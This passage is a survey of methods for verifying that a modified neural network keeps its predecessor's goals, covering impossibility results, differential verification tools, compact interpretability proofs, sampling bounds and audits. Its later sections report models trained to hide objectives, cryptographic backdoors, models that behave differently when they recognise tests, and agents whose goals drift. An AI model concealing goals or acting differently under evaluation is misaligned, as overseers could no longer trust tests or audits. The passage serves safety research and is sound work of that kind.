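- Rice's theorem rules out a general method when the inputs are unlimited.
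- Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a safe system might have no proof of safety.
- Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can list every statement of first-order logic that is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita takes this to rule out certifying safety on every possible finite hardware configuration.
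- Checking one finite structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, provided that the specification needs a logic with unrestricted recursion.

None of these prevents a proof about one deployed network. If the network has finitely many inputs, running it on all of them would itself be a proof, so neither Rice nor Gödel stands in the way. A developer usually needs a guarantee for one configuration and not for all possible ones, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the check for a single fixed configuration is decidable. The PSPACE result is about cost and does not apply to the simple input-output properties that neural-network verifiers usually check. (The paper's further claims about systems that keep rewriting themselves concern repeated changes.)

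*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five "pillars of impossibility", one of which concerns verification. Yao assumes an architecture that can represent any yes-or-no function on m inputs, and requires safety on every input. Proving safety is then coNP-complete, which means that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. A deployed network could satisfy both premises, but they concern what the architecture could compute with some choice of weights, so they do not show that the weights produced by training are hard to check.

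The paper also claims that its barriers remain when some errors are acceptable, but its theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest possible nonzero error rate, which amounts to allowing no errors. Yao puts this threshold at roughly 2^−m and argues that sufficiently complex systems cannot meet a practical requirement of one error in a billion. But the threshold falls as m grows. If it is exactly 2^−m, one in a billion is above it once m reaches 30, so the theorem does not cover that requirement for more complex systems.

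The argument also depends on the claim that safe networks have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so that training would almost never find one. The two-unit network is a counterexample. Its output never exceeds 1, so small changes to all its weights would still leave it below a limit of 1.5.

### Which guarantee to give up

The conflict between soundness, completeness and speed is real even though these papers overstate it. If no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, no verifier can have all three for every ReLU network. Any two are possible:

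- Branch and bound is sound and complete, but it may take exponential time.
- Simple bound propagation is sound and fast, but not complete.
- A tester who approves every system with a high enough score is fast and always gives a verdict, but some of the approvals will be wrong.

A verifier for goal preservation should be sound, even if it sometimes answers "unknown", because a false proof could lead a developer to deploy a successor whose goals have changed. With an answer of "unknown", the developer at least knows that the question is still open. But a verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound and fast, yet useless. A sound verifier's practical value depends on how many useful properties it can prove, which the impossibility theorems do not determine.

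### What this means for an ordinary network

A hardness theorem is about the difficulty of solving every problem in an infinite family, so it doesn't establish how hard one particular network is to check. Großmann makes a similar point about restricted systems. Engineers use model checkers on circuits even though the general problem is PSPACE-complete, and verifiers resolved every VGG16 instance in the competition despite the network's size.

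Yao replies that worst cases matter more for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals would seek out the rare situations where it could do harm. But this confuses the input on which a network behaves worst with the network that is hardest to verify. A proof that covers every allowed input covers the worst one, and a system's search for harmful situations does not by itself make its weights harder to analyse.

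Deliberately hidden behaviour could make verification harder. Yao sketches a network whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that verifying the network would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. A developer who suspects tampering therefore has less reason to expect verification to be easy. It may be easier for a network that came from ordinary training, but the only way to find out is to run the verifier.

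Another reply is to build systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita attributes this proposal to Melo and colleagues, who published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 and also restricted the systems to finite configurations. The second restriction is essential because a property of a program that always halts can still be undecidable. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program M for n steps, and report "unsafe" if M has stopped by then and "safe" otherwise. This program always halts, but it reports "safe" for every n only if M never stops, so checking that it always reports "safe" would again mean solving the halting problem. Limiting n makes the problem decidable.

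An ordinary network already meets both conditions, because each pass through its layers takes a fixed number of steps and developers limit the length of its input and output. The check is therefore decidable, but meeting the two conditions doesn't reduce the computation it requires.

Designers can make the check easier by choosing components with verification in mind. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters, because their proof that verification is hard relies on such counters. They show that the upper bound on difficulty is lower for one restricted class, in which attention heads look only at earlier positions and break ties in favour of the leftmost. That bound is still exponential time, and it assumes a program that can guess the right answer and only has to confirm it. Agarwal suggests full verification for narrow components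 with limited inputs, such as embedded controllers.

These choices come too late for a network already trained without verification in mind. For such a network, the most useful option is to use a sound verifier that may return "unknown", and to check properties over sets of inputs small enough for a proof to succeed. The developer could instead replace the network with one designed for verification, but would then have to show that the replacement kept the original's goals.

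## Checking a modified network against the one it replaces

A developer can use a verifier to try to prove that a modified network agrees with its predecessor, without writing a separate specification. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, compare this to the software engineering practice of using one version of a program as an "oracle" for testing the next.

It is easier to specify that a modified network must agree with the one it replaces than to specify its goal. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, give this as a reason to study equivalence, since specifying what a network should do is at best a partly solved problem. But an equivalence check also treats the original network's faults as correct, so a modified network that fixes one of them may fail.

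### Four relations between predecessor and successor

A developer can require any of the following for every input in a chosen set X:

- **Outputs within ε.** Each output of the successor differs from the predecessor's by less than ε.
- **Same top choice.** Both networks give their highest score to the same option.
- **Same confident choice.** The networks make the same top choice wherever the predecessor's confidence is at least δ. Classifiers usually compute confidence with the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.
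- **Listed properties.** The successor satisfies every property on a list that the predecessor satisfied.

These run roughly from strongest to weakest, but the order isn't strict. If the predecessor scores two options at 0.51 and 0.49 and the successor scores them at 0.49 and 0.51, each output differs by only 0.02, yet the choice has changed. Conversely, if the scores go from 3 and 1 to 30 and 10, the choice is the same but the outputs are far apart.

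If each of the modified network's scores differs from its predecessor's by less than ε, an option that led by at least 2ε still leads. A confidence of at least δ implies a lead of at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)) over every other option. For ε = 1, the required lead is 2, which any confidence above about 88% guarantees. Proving that the scores differ by less than 1 therefore also proves that the networks choose the same option wherever the predecessor is at least 89% confident.

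Some listed properties carry over in the same way. The two-unit network's output is at most 1, so any successor whose output stays within 0.1 of it satisfies "at most 1.5" without a new proof. A successor that always chooses the same advice as an ACAS Xu network also satisfies Property 3 if the predecessor did, because that property depends only on which advice the network chooses.

Otherwise the developer has to check the list again, though some of the earlier work may help. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes IVAN, a tool that reuses successful case splits for a related network. Reusing the splits is safe because the cases cover every input whatever the weights are. The old limits on each unit's values are less reliable. According to *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026), even a small change to the weights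 can alter which units are active, so limits from before a fine-tuning run may be only approximately valid.

### Tracking the difference

A verifier could bound the outputs of the two networks separately and subtract, but this can give very loose bounds on the difference. For example, if the weight on h₁ in the output of the two-unit network is raised from 1 to 1.1, simple ranges put both hidden units between 0 and 1, so the old output lies between 0 and 2 and the new one between 0 and 2.1. The difference, new minus old, then lies in [−2, 2.1]. The lower limit would be reached only if the old network output 2 and the new one output 0 on the same input.

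Differential verification bounds the difference itself, layer by layer. If h and h′ are the values of a unit in the old and new networks, and w and w′ are the weights on it, then

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h.

The first term on the right carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that this layer's new weight creates. In the example, the hidden layers are identical, so h′ − h is 0 for both units. Only one output weight has changed, which adds 0.1 × h₁. The difference therefore lies in [0, 0.1], which is its exact range.

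The method also has to follow the difference through the units themselves. Suppose the developer had instead changed the first hidden unit to max(0, 1.1x₁ − x₂). Before the unit replaces negative values with zero, the difference is 0.1x₁, which lies between 0 and 0.1. This difference passes through unchanged if the unit is active in both networks, becomes zero if it is inactive in both, and shrinks but keeps its sign if it is active in only one. The output difference is therefore again in [0, 0.1].

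*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an extreme case, comparing two copies of the same small network. Tracking the difference between the copies immediately proves that it is 0, whereas analyzing each copy separately accumulates errors that do not cancel.

The method relies on matching each unit with its counterpart. If retraining only swapped the two hidden units, the verifier would compare max(0, x₁ − x₂) with max(0, x₂ − x₁). With simple ranges, the difference between each unit and its counterpart lies between −1 and 1, so the output difference lies in [−2, 2], no better than before. A developer could first look for an order that matches the units, but there may be none if the successor has a different design.

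When the bounds are too wide, the verifier can split the set of inputs and try again on each part. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose splitting on whether the difference at a chosen unit is positive or negative. They compare one network's outputs on two similar inputs, not two networks, and their method is still incomplete. But they split on the same kind of difference, so the idea might help with successors too.

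### NeuroDiff and VeryDiff

Paulsen and Wang's tool, NeuroDiff, improved on ReluDiff, an earlier program from the same group. Their example compares a small network, with two inputs between −2 and 2 and two hidden layers of two units, to a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Analyzing the two networks separately places the difference between their outputs between −21.83 and 21.12, and ReluDiff narrows this range to −3.11 to 2.56. NeuroDiff uses linear bounds instead of constant ones for each unit's difference, which narrows the range to −1.97 to 1.42. It also introduces a new variable for some of the differences so that errors can partly cancel in later layers, which narrows the range further to −1.65 to 1.18.

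Paulsen and Wang tested the program NeuroDiff on 49 networks, the largest of which had four layers of 1,024 units and recognised handwritten digits. One test required the original network and its successor to give scores less than 1 apart, whatever values 24 of an image's pixels took. NeuroDiff proved this for 99 of 100 images within half an hour each, while an improved version of ReluDiff proved it for 1. On some tasks NeuroDiff was over 1,000 times faster. However, each successor was the original network with its weights cut from 32 bits to 16, a much smaller change than retraining. Teuber and colleagues found that NeuroDiff checks just one output, usually the predicted one.

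Their own tool, VeryDiff, tracks the difference with zonotopes, which preserve more of the dependence on the input. They tested it on networks from which they or earlier researchers had removed units or weights (a form of compression called pruning), in some cases followed by further training. They also ran VeryDiff with the tracking switched off, so that it bounded the two networks separately:

| Networks and relation | Checks | Proofs with tracking | Proofs without tracking |
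|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned: outputs within 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 149 |
| Digits, pruned: outputs within 1 | 701 | 352 | 23 |
| Digits, pruned and retrained: outputs within 1 | 3,200 | 484 | 106 |
| Digits, pruned: same top choice | 1,199 | 885 | 895 |
| Digits, pruned and retrained: same top choice | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 |

Tracking hardly mattered for ACAS Xu, probably because a verifier can divide the ranges of its five inputs finely enough without it. It made a large difference for the digit networks, which have 784 inputs. But after retraining, VeryDiff settled only about a quarter of the output-distance checks, even counting the 310 counterexamples it found.

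VeryDiff also did better than α,β-CROWN, which can compare two networks if someone first merges them into one. On the pruned digit networks, α,β-CROWN proved 175 of the 701 properties, half as many as VeryDiff, but found more counterexamples (110 against 62). These figures understate what α,β-CROWN can do, because it normally uses graphics processors and the researchers ran every tool on a single processor thread for two minutes.

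The method worked best when the successor's weights were close to the predecessor's. In experiments on networks that classify grains of rice, tracking sped up VeryDiff by a median factor of over 100 when the absolute weight changes added up to less than 20. The speed-up shrank as the changes grew, and was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two. So differential verification suits light modifications of shallow networks, whereas a new generation of a language model normally involves extensive changes to a deep network.

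### Why the same top choice is harder to prove

Tracking didn't help prove that the two networks make the same top choice in either set of digit networks, and its extra computation slightly reduced the number of proofs. Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a limit of differential verification in general. Suppose the predecessor ranks option A above option B, and the verifier has shown that A's lead can fall by up to 0.1 in the successor. If it has shown only that A's lead in the predecessor is at least 0, A's lead in the successor could be −0.1, and the choice could change. The bound on the difference helps only if A's lead in the predecessor is larger than the possible fall.

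This is why the researchers introduced the confidence-based relation. For δ = 0.9, A must lead by at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so the verifier can ignore any input on which the predecessor was nearly tied. The relation can then hold over a much larger set than the neighbourhood of one image.

They tested VeryDiff on small networks, with 40 to 160 hidden units, that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The checks covered all inputs within a set distance of the average, at most three standard deviations, and confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999. In 1,600 checks, VeryDiff found 1,427 counterexamples and completed 77 proofs, while α,β-CROWN completed 18. Some of the successors had lost about half their accuracy in pruning. For one that had lost almost none, VeryDiff proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in five minutes. Without tracking, it had covered only 19% of the inputs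 after ten minutes.

Proofs at the highest confidence thresholds show little, because a network may almost never be 99.99999% confident. If no input meets the threshold, any successor would pass the check.

### Compressed, fine-tuned and very large models

In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) study how far a deployed network can deviate from the original after quantisation. This form of compression stores the network's numbers as small integers, so each unit rounds its value and caps it at a maximum. The researchers bound these two operations together because treating them separately adds more error.

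Debbas and colleagues analyse the two networks separately and subtract the results, whereas an existing tool, QEBVerif, tracks the difference between them. On the ACAS Xu networks, their more precise method gave bounds about 70–85% narrower than a version of QEBVerif for the two smallest ranges of inputs, but QEBVerif's bounds were tighter for larger ranges. Tracking the difference therefore isn't always the better choice. Exact methods also exist, but they scale poorly to larger networks.

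Such a bound could extend a proof about the original network to the quantised one, provided the original satisfied its property by a large enough margin. Rounding is still a concern for ordinary networks. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that no available equivalence verifier, including theirs, comes with a principled argument that its results hold under floating-point arithmetic.

For larger networks, a formula can replace the search. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) bounds the change in output by multiplying the change in each layer's weights by the most that the other layers could magnify it. In the two-unit example, the output weight changes by 0.1, the inputs are at most 1, and the formula assumes that the hidden layer can at most double them. The bound is therefore 0.2, twice the true maximum. The overestimate grows quickly with depth.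 If each of ten layers could double its input, the formula would multiply a change in the first layer by 512.

Another approach restricts how the weights may change without specifying how the model must behave. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the risk that someone who fine-tunes a model might insert a hidden fault or remove its safety training. It describes proofs that a model differs from a trusted base model only in permitted ways, for example by a change that is small in total, affects few weights, or has low rank (is built from a few simple patterns). The proofs reveal nothing else about the weights.

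Such a proof shows that a fine-tuner kept to the agreed kind of update, but not that the update was harmless. The two output weights of the two-unit network form a single row, so any change to them has rank one. Changing both from 1 to −1 would satisfy the strictest rank limit but reverse the sign of every output. A limit on the size of the change would be more informative, because the formula can convert it into a limit on the outputs. For a deep network, however, the output limit may be too loose to use.

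"Equivalence" often has a narrower meaning for very large models. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of a model in different software frameworks, and cites TrainVerify, a tool that checks whether training spread over many machines performs the intended computation. These checks can catch programming errors but don't compare a model with a successor that has learned something different.

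### Whether agreement preserves a goal

Even a tolerance of zero would not show that the delivery robot had kept its goal. In buildings where the charging point is beside the exit, a predecessor that heads for the charging point and a successor that heads for the exit can give exactly the same outputs. The check could distinguish them only if its inputs included buildings where the charging point and the exit are apart.

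The proof also assumes that both networks receive the same input, but their inputs may differ once they act. A successor might steer one degree to the left of its predecessor and pass a check with a tolerance of two degrees. After 50 metres without a correction, it would be almost 0.9 metres to one side. If that puts it on the road, its camera may show scenes outside X, which the proof does not cover.

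If the two networks agreed exactly on every input they could receive, the successor would preserve any goal that consists in how the system behaves, even if nobody knew what that goal was. Exact agreement is a reasonable aim for a compressed network, which only has to be smaller or faster. But a successor that is supposed to deliver more parcels or give better answers has to act differently on some inputs. Even pruned networks usually fail a strict check over a large set of inputs. Teuber and colleagues point out that pruning invariably changes a network's behaviour.

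The relation based on confidence is a partial compromise, because it lets the successor differ wherever the predecessor was unsure. However, it relies on the predecessor being right when it is confident. The image classifier that labelled a sloth as a race car was over 99% confident, so a successor that corrected the mistake would fail the check. Better calibration, which makes confidence match accuracy, would reduce the problem but not remove it. A perfectly calibrated network is still wrong about 1% of the time when it is 99% confident, and a successor that corrected those errors would also fail.

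### Allowing better means to the same end

A developer can allow improvement by comparing only the part of the output that expresses the goal. If a robot's network outputs both a destination and a route, the developer can require the same destination and ignore the route. The same-top-choice relation already works this way, since it compares the chosen options and ignores their scores. But if the network outputs only steering commands, there is no separate destination to compare. The developer would have to find the destination in the network's activations, which again raises the problem of choosing an alignment map.

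The relation can also be one-sided, so that the successor may differ as long as it does at least as well. For example, suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle that is x metres away, with x between 0 and 1. The predecessor outputs 0.8x and the successor outputs 0.95x. At one metre the outputs differ by 0.15, so the successor fails a check with a tolerance of 0.1. But its error, 0.05x, is never larger than the predecessor's, 0.2x, so it meets the one-sided requirement. A verifier could prove the one-sided requirement for small networks, and the query format by Roy and colleagues allows a single query to refer to both networks.

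But the predecessor's low estimates may have been a deliberate precaution. If the owners wanted estimates at least 10% below the true distance, the successor has lost that safety margin and is worse despite being more accurate. The predecessor's outputs don't show whether the 20% underestimate was an error or a precaution. Someone has to say what counts as better, which is much of the work that using the predecessor as a reference was meant to avoid.

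An observer who infers the standard from the predecessor's behaviour must still decide which of the predecessor's actions were mistakes. If the observer assumes there were none, no successor can score higher than the predecessor on the inferred reward function, so a successor that appears to be an improvement can at best match its score.

A one-sided check still requires less than an absolute specification, since the developer needs a way to compare two results but not a pass mark. This could be useful for planning routes, where a shorter time is better even if the shortest possible time is unknown. For a robot that acts over many steps, the verifier would have to compare total rewards using a model of the surroundings, which limits such proofs to simple systems for now. Neither NeuroDiff nor VeryDiff performs a one-sided check. Developers can already recheck a list of properties, which allows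 any improvement but also any change of goal that the list doesn't rule out.

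## Evidence when a full proof is out of reach

When a verifier can't settle a question about a network or its successor, developers rely on weaker evidence, from a guarantee about how often a network is right to ordinary test results.

### Proofs shortened by understanding

Running a network on every possible input would prove how accurate it is, but this proof is usually far too long to carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) shortens such proofs by using an explanation of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such explanations in a network's weights and activations.

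The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head, which takes a weighted average of contributions from the input numbers. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

In these models, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so for the input 5, 20, 30, 31, about 77% of the weight goes to 31 and nearly all the rest to 30.

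A compact proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads a model's weights and calculates a number, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. An explanation of how the model works helps researchers design a fast program, but the proof doesn't rely on that explanation being true. If the explanation is wrong, the program returns a low number, but the guarantee still holds.

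One program uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. To show that a model is right on 7, 50, 12, 30, it checks simpler inputs such as 7, 50, 7, 30 and 12, 50, 12, 30, which contain only one number besides the largest and the last. Roughly, a mixture of 7 and 12 can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. Faster programs simplify further, for example by treating all numbers much smaller than the largest as the most harmful of them.

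| What the program does | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assumes the worst about much smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximates two of the model's matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 programs and tested the approach on another 604 models with inputs of other lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

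Some of the loss comes from bounding parts of a calculation separately, which also weakens simple bound propagation. Gross and colleagues reduced it by moving the predictable part of one term into another before finding the minimum of each. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee in the table falls to 34.9%.

### Why small errors can ruin the guarantee

Every simplification leaves an error, and the program has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 and the program has ignored 100 small terms, each equal to 0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 1. But unless someone can prove that they cancel, the program must allow for a sum of −10, which would reverse the answer. It therefore can't count that input as correct, even though the network almost certainly gets it right.

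When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices that a model multiplies together, each error was small, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The guaranteed accuracy fell to almost zero. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, in which case better interpretability would not fix the proof.

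The method works for any score with a formal definition, not just accuracy. For goals, writing that score is still the original difficulty. An average can also hide the cases that matter most. With a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy, the model might still be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a successor with a different goal might need only a few of those inputs to pursue it.

### From toy arithmetic to language models

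Later work applied compact proofs to networks with more complicated layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the model's main layer, but not how the layer worked. Yip and colleagues found that each unit computes the area of a rectangle under a curve, so the whole layer approximates an integral. This let them bound the layer's error without running all 3,481 pairs.

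A proof can also help to choose between explanations. Two research groups had studied networks that combine permutations (ways of reordering a list) and had reached incompatible conclusions about the algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could get no useful guarantee from either account alone. Their own account, which draws on both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on permutations of five objects, and the check ran three times faster than trying every input. That is useful evidence for the new account, though it leaves more than half the networks without so strong a guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare four interpretability methods and call compact proofs a promising approach. (Jaburi worked on both papers.)

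In all of this work, people had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes automating this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of many layers using one shared list of features. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the resulting bounds were informative for individual layers but guaranteed nothing about the whole model.

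Much of the error arises when several features affect the same unit. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total on average. Training with a penalty for such overlaps raised this to 80%, but also increased the crosscoder's own error by 20%. However, each layer can magnify the error from the one before, so fewer overlaps may not be enough for a deep model.

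### Proving that part of a network does the work

A circuit is a set of parts of a network that supposedly produces a certain behaviour. To find one, researchers usually remove parts by replacing their activations with zeros or averages, then check that the outputs hardly change on some sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the circuit's outputs stay close to the network's for every input in a region. They run the circuit and the full network on the same input and bound the difference between their outputs, much as an equivalence check does for a predecessor and a successor.

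They compared their circuits with ones that had passed only the sample test:

| Images | Sample-tested circuits that held for the whole region | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Every proved circuit held by construction and was at most about a quarter larger on average. The sample test took less than a third of a second. Whether a circuit held also depended on what replaced the removed parts. When those parts could take any value that inputs in the region could produce, only 33% to 63% of the ordinary circuits still matched the network.

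A proof that one circuit reproduces a network's behaviour doesn't exclude a different explanation. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six parts, whose combined output always equals the second of two inputs. One part computes this by itself, and two others can also compute it, but only together. Causal abstraction has the same difficulty with rival goals.

Researchers often interpret a language model through a stand-in, a simpler network trained to imitate one layer using features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these interpretations are. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. In the worst-affected layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one type of stand-in kept only about 8 or 9 of the 20. When another model rephrased the whole sentence,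 about 2 remained. Newer models kept more features but still lost many. In one case, a slightly reworded request about cultivating a pathogen activated features for workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the labels might have approved it.

Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the difference between GPT-2's layers and their stand-ins over regions containing rephrased inputs. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90%, but they could still prove that only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features would stay in place. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to rephrasing. It changed its next-word prediction in 21% of the single-synonym tests. The verifier can't yet follow a whole region of inputs through the full model, so they built a separate region at each layer from examples. As a result, their proofs don't cover every rephrasing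 that the region was meant to represent.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also targets pretrained transformers. It replaces the stack of layers with a linear approximation around one input and certifies that an internal mechanism persists in a limited neighbourhood of that input. A claim that a chatbot has a particular goal would need to cover far more inputs than one such neighbourhood contains.

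### Estimates that assume independence

In the example with 100 small terms, a proof has to allow for a sum of −10, although a sum near 0 is far more likely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing ways to estimate the likely value instead, by treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason in the weights to think otherwise.

For example, in the two-unit network from earlier, one unit is active when x₁ is greater than x₂, and the other when x₂ is greater than x₁. If the inputs are random, each unit is active half the time, so a first estimate is that both are active at once a quarter of the time. Someone who then reads the weights can see that the units respond to opposite signs of the same difference and correct the estimate to zero. Neither step requires running the network.

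Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned the idea into an algorithm for simple layered networks. The algorithm starts from a description of the inputs and calculates an approximate description of the activations in each layer:

1. It records the average and spread of each activation and how pairs of activations vary together. More expensive versions also record how far the activations depart from a bell curve.
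2. It calculates how these quantities change when the next layer multiplies the activations by its weights.
3. It calculates the effect of the units with a formula. If a unit's input follows a standard bell curve, for example, the average of max(0, z) is about 0.399.

At the last layer, the algorithm produces an estimate of the network's average output. The researchers prove that for wide enough networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, a version of the algorithm matches the accuracy of sampling and is faster by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

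The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Random sampling with that budget would usually find no cases.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use such estimates to prevent catastrophic behaviour. Under the plan described in its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, developers would estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe and train it until the estimate was acceptably small. This plan also depends on a formal specification, because developers would need a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the organisation's main goal in 2025 was to outperform random sampling. This goal rests on a belief called the "matching sampling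 principle", that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that analyses the network's structure can do so at least as well. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, treats the principle as a conjecture.

An estimate does not guarantee anything about a particular network. The theorem by Wu and colleagues limits the average error over networks with random weights, and training makes weights far from random. A hidden trigger could make seemingly unrelated units fire together, and the estimate would be much too low until someone found the connection. The researchers describe trained networks and deliberately manipulated ones as open problems, and think both would probably require access to the training history or to the process that selected the weights. The inputs they study also follow a simple mathematical distribution, but nobody has a formula for the conversations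 a chatbot will have.

### What clean tests show

Most evidence about large models comes from testing samples of their behaviour. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n. After 30,000 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

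That may not be good enough for a widely used system. At one failure in 10,000, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would fail 100 times a day. Supporting a limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion clean trials. A single failure among the 30,000 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 6,300.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester generates 30,000 prompts by slightly rewording 300 originals, the evidence may be little stronger than that from 300 trials, for which the bound is 1 in 100. Rerunning the same prompts after the developer has fixed every failure creates the same kind of problem, because the developer has fitted the system to the test.

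The trials must also come from the situations in which people will use the system. A delivery robot might pass 30,000 tests in buildings where the charging point is beside the exit. If 1% of its later work is in buildings with a different layout and it always fails there, its overall failure rate is 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% limit that the tests seemed to support, and more tests in the original buildings would not reveal the problem.

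A system that can recognise tests makes the problem worse, because it may behave well during every trial and differently afterwards. The bound then describes only its behaviour in situations it classifies as tests. This could happen without any plan to deceive, for example if a model has learned to be more cautious when given contrived stories about stolen passwords. Testers can make the tests more realistic, but they can't calculate how much of the difference in behaviour remains.

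### Experiments with a known goal

Researchers can test whether these methods find goals by training a system in which they already know what to look for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end. They could still avoid obstacles, so they had not simply lost skill. This is the same ambiguity as in the delivery robot example, but in a real network, and no test on the original levels would have revealed it.

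Another agent had to collect keys to open chests, which gave the reward. In training there were more chests than keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. The experiments show that an agent can learn something other than the intended goal even if the reward function is correct. They don't show exactly what the agents learned. In the coin experiment, for example, "go right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the agent's behavior.

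Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. According to one of these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of the flaws and to conceal this. The model also exploited flaws left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

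Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective by using interpretability tools, searching the data and trying to get the model to reveal it. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it. This is encouraging for developers, who have the weights and the data. But the training documents described the objective, which gave the investigators clues. A goal that emerged gradually from ordinary training might leave no such description.

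*AuditBench* (2026) made the exercise repeatable with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Some tools that had worked well by themselves did not help the agent find more behaviours. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that used other models to write varied questions for the model under investigation and examined only its answers. The hidden behaviour was easier to find in models that had learned it from documents than in models that had learned it from demonstrations.

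These experiments measure how often an audit finds planted goals, and that rate depends heavily on how the researchers planted them. No comparable rate exists for goals that nobody planted, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model has no such goals.

### Drift without any change in the weights

A language-model agent can also abandon a goal during a single task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then pressured them to pursue a competing one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. Agents tended to drift more as they became more likely to repeat patterns from their own long histories.

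*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models, which mostly resisted the pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could see what it had done, many of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This makes it risky to replace a system in the middle of a task, because a successor that would have kept the goal on its own may copy its predecessor's drift.

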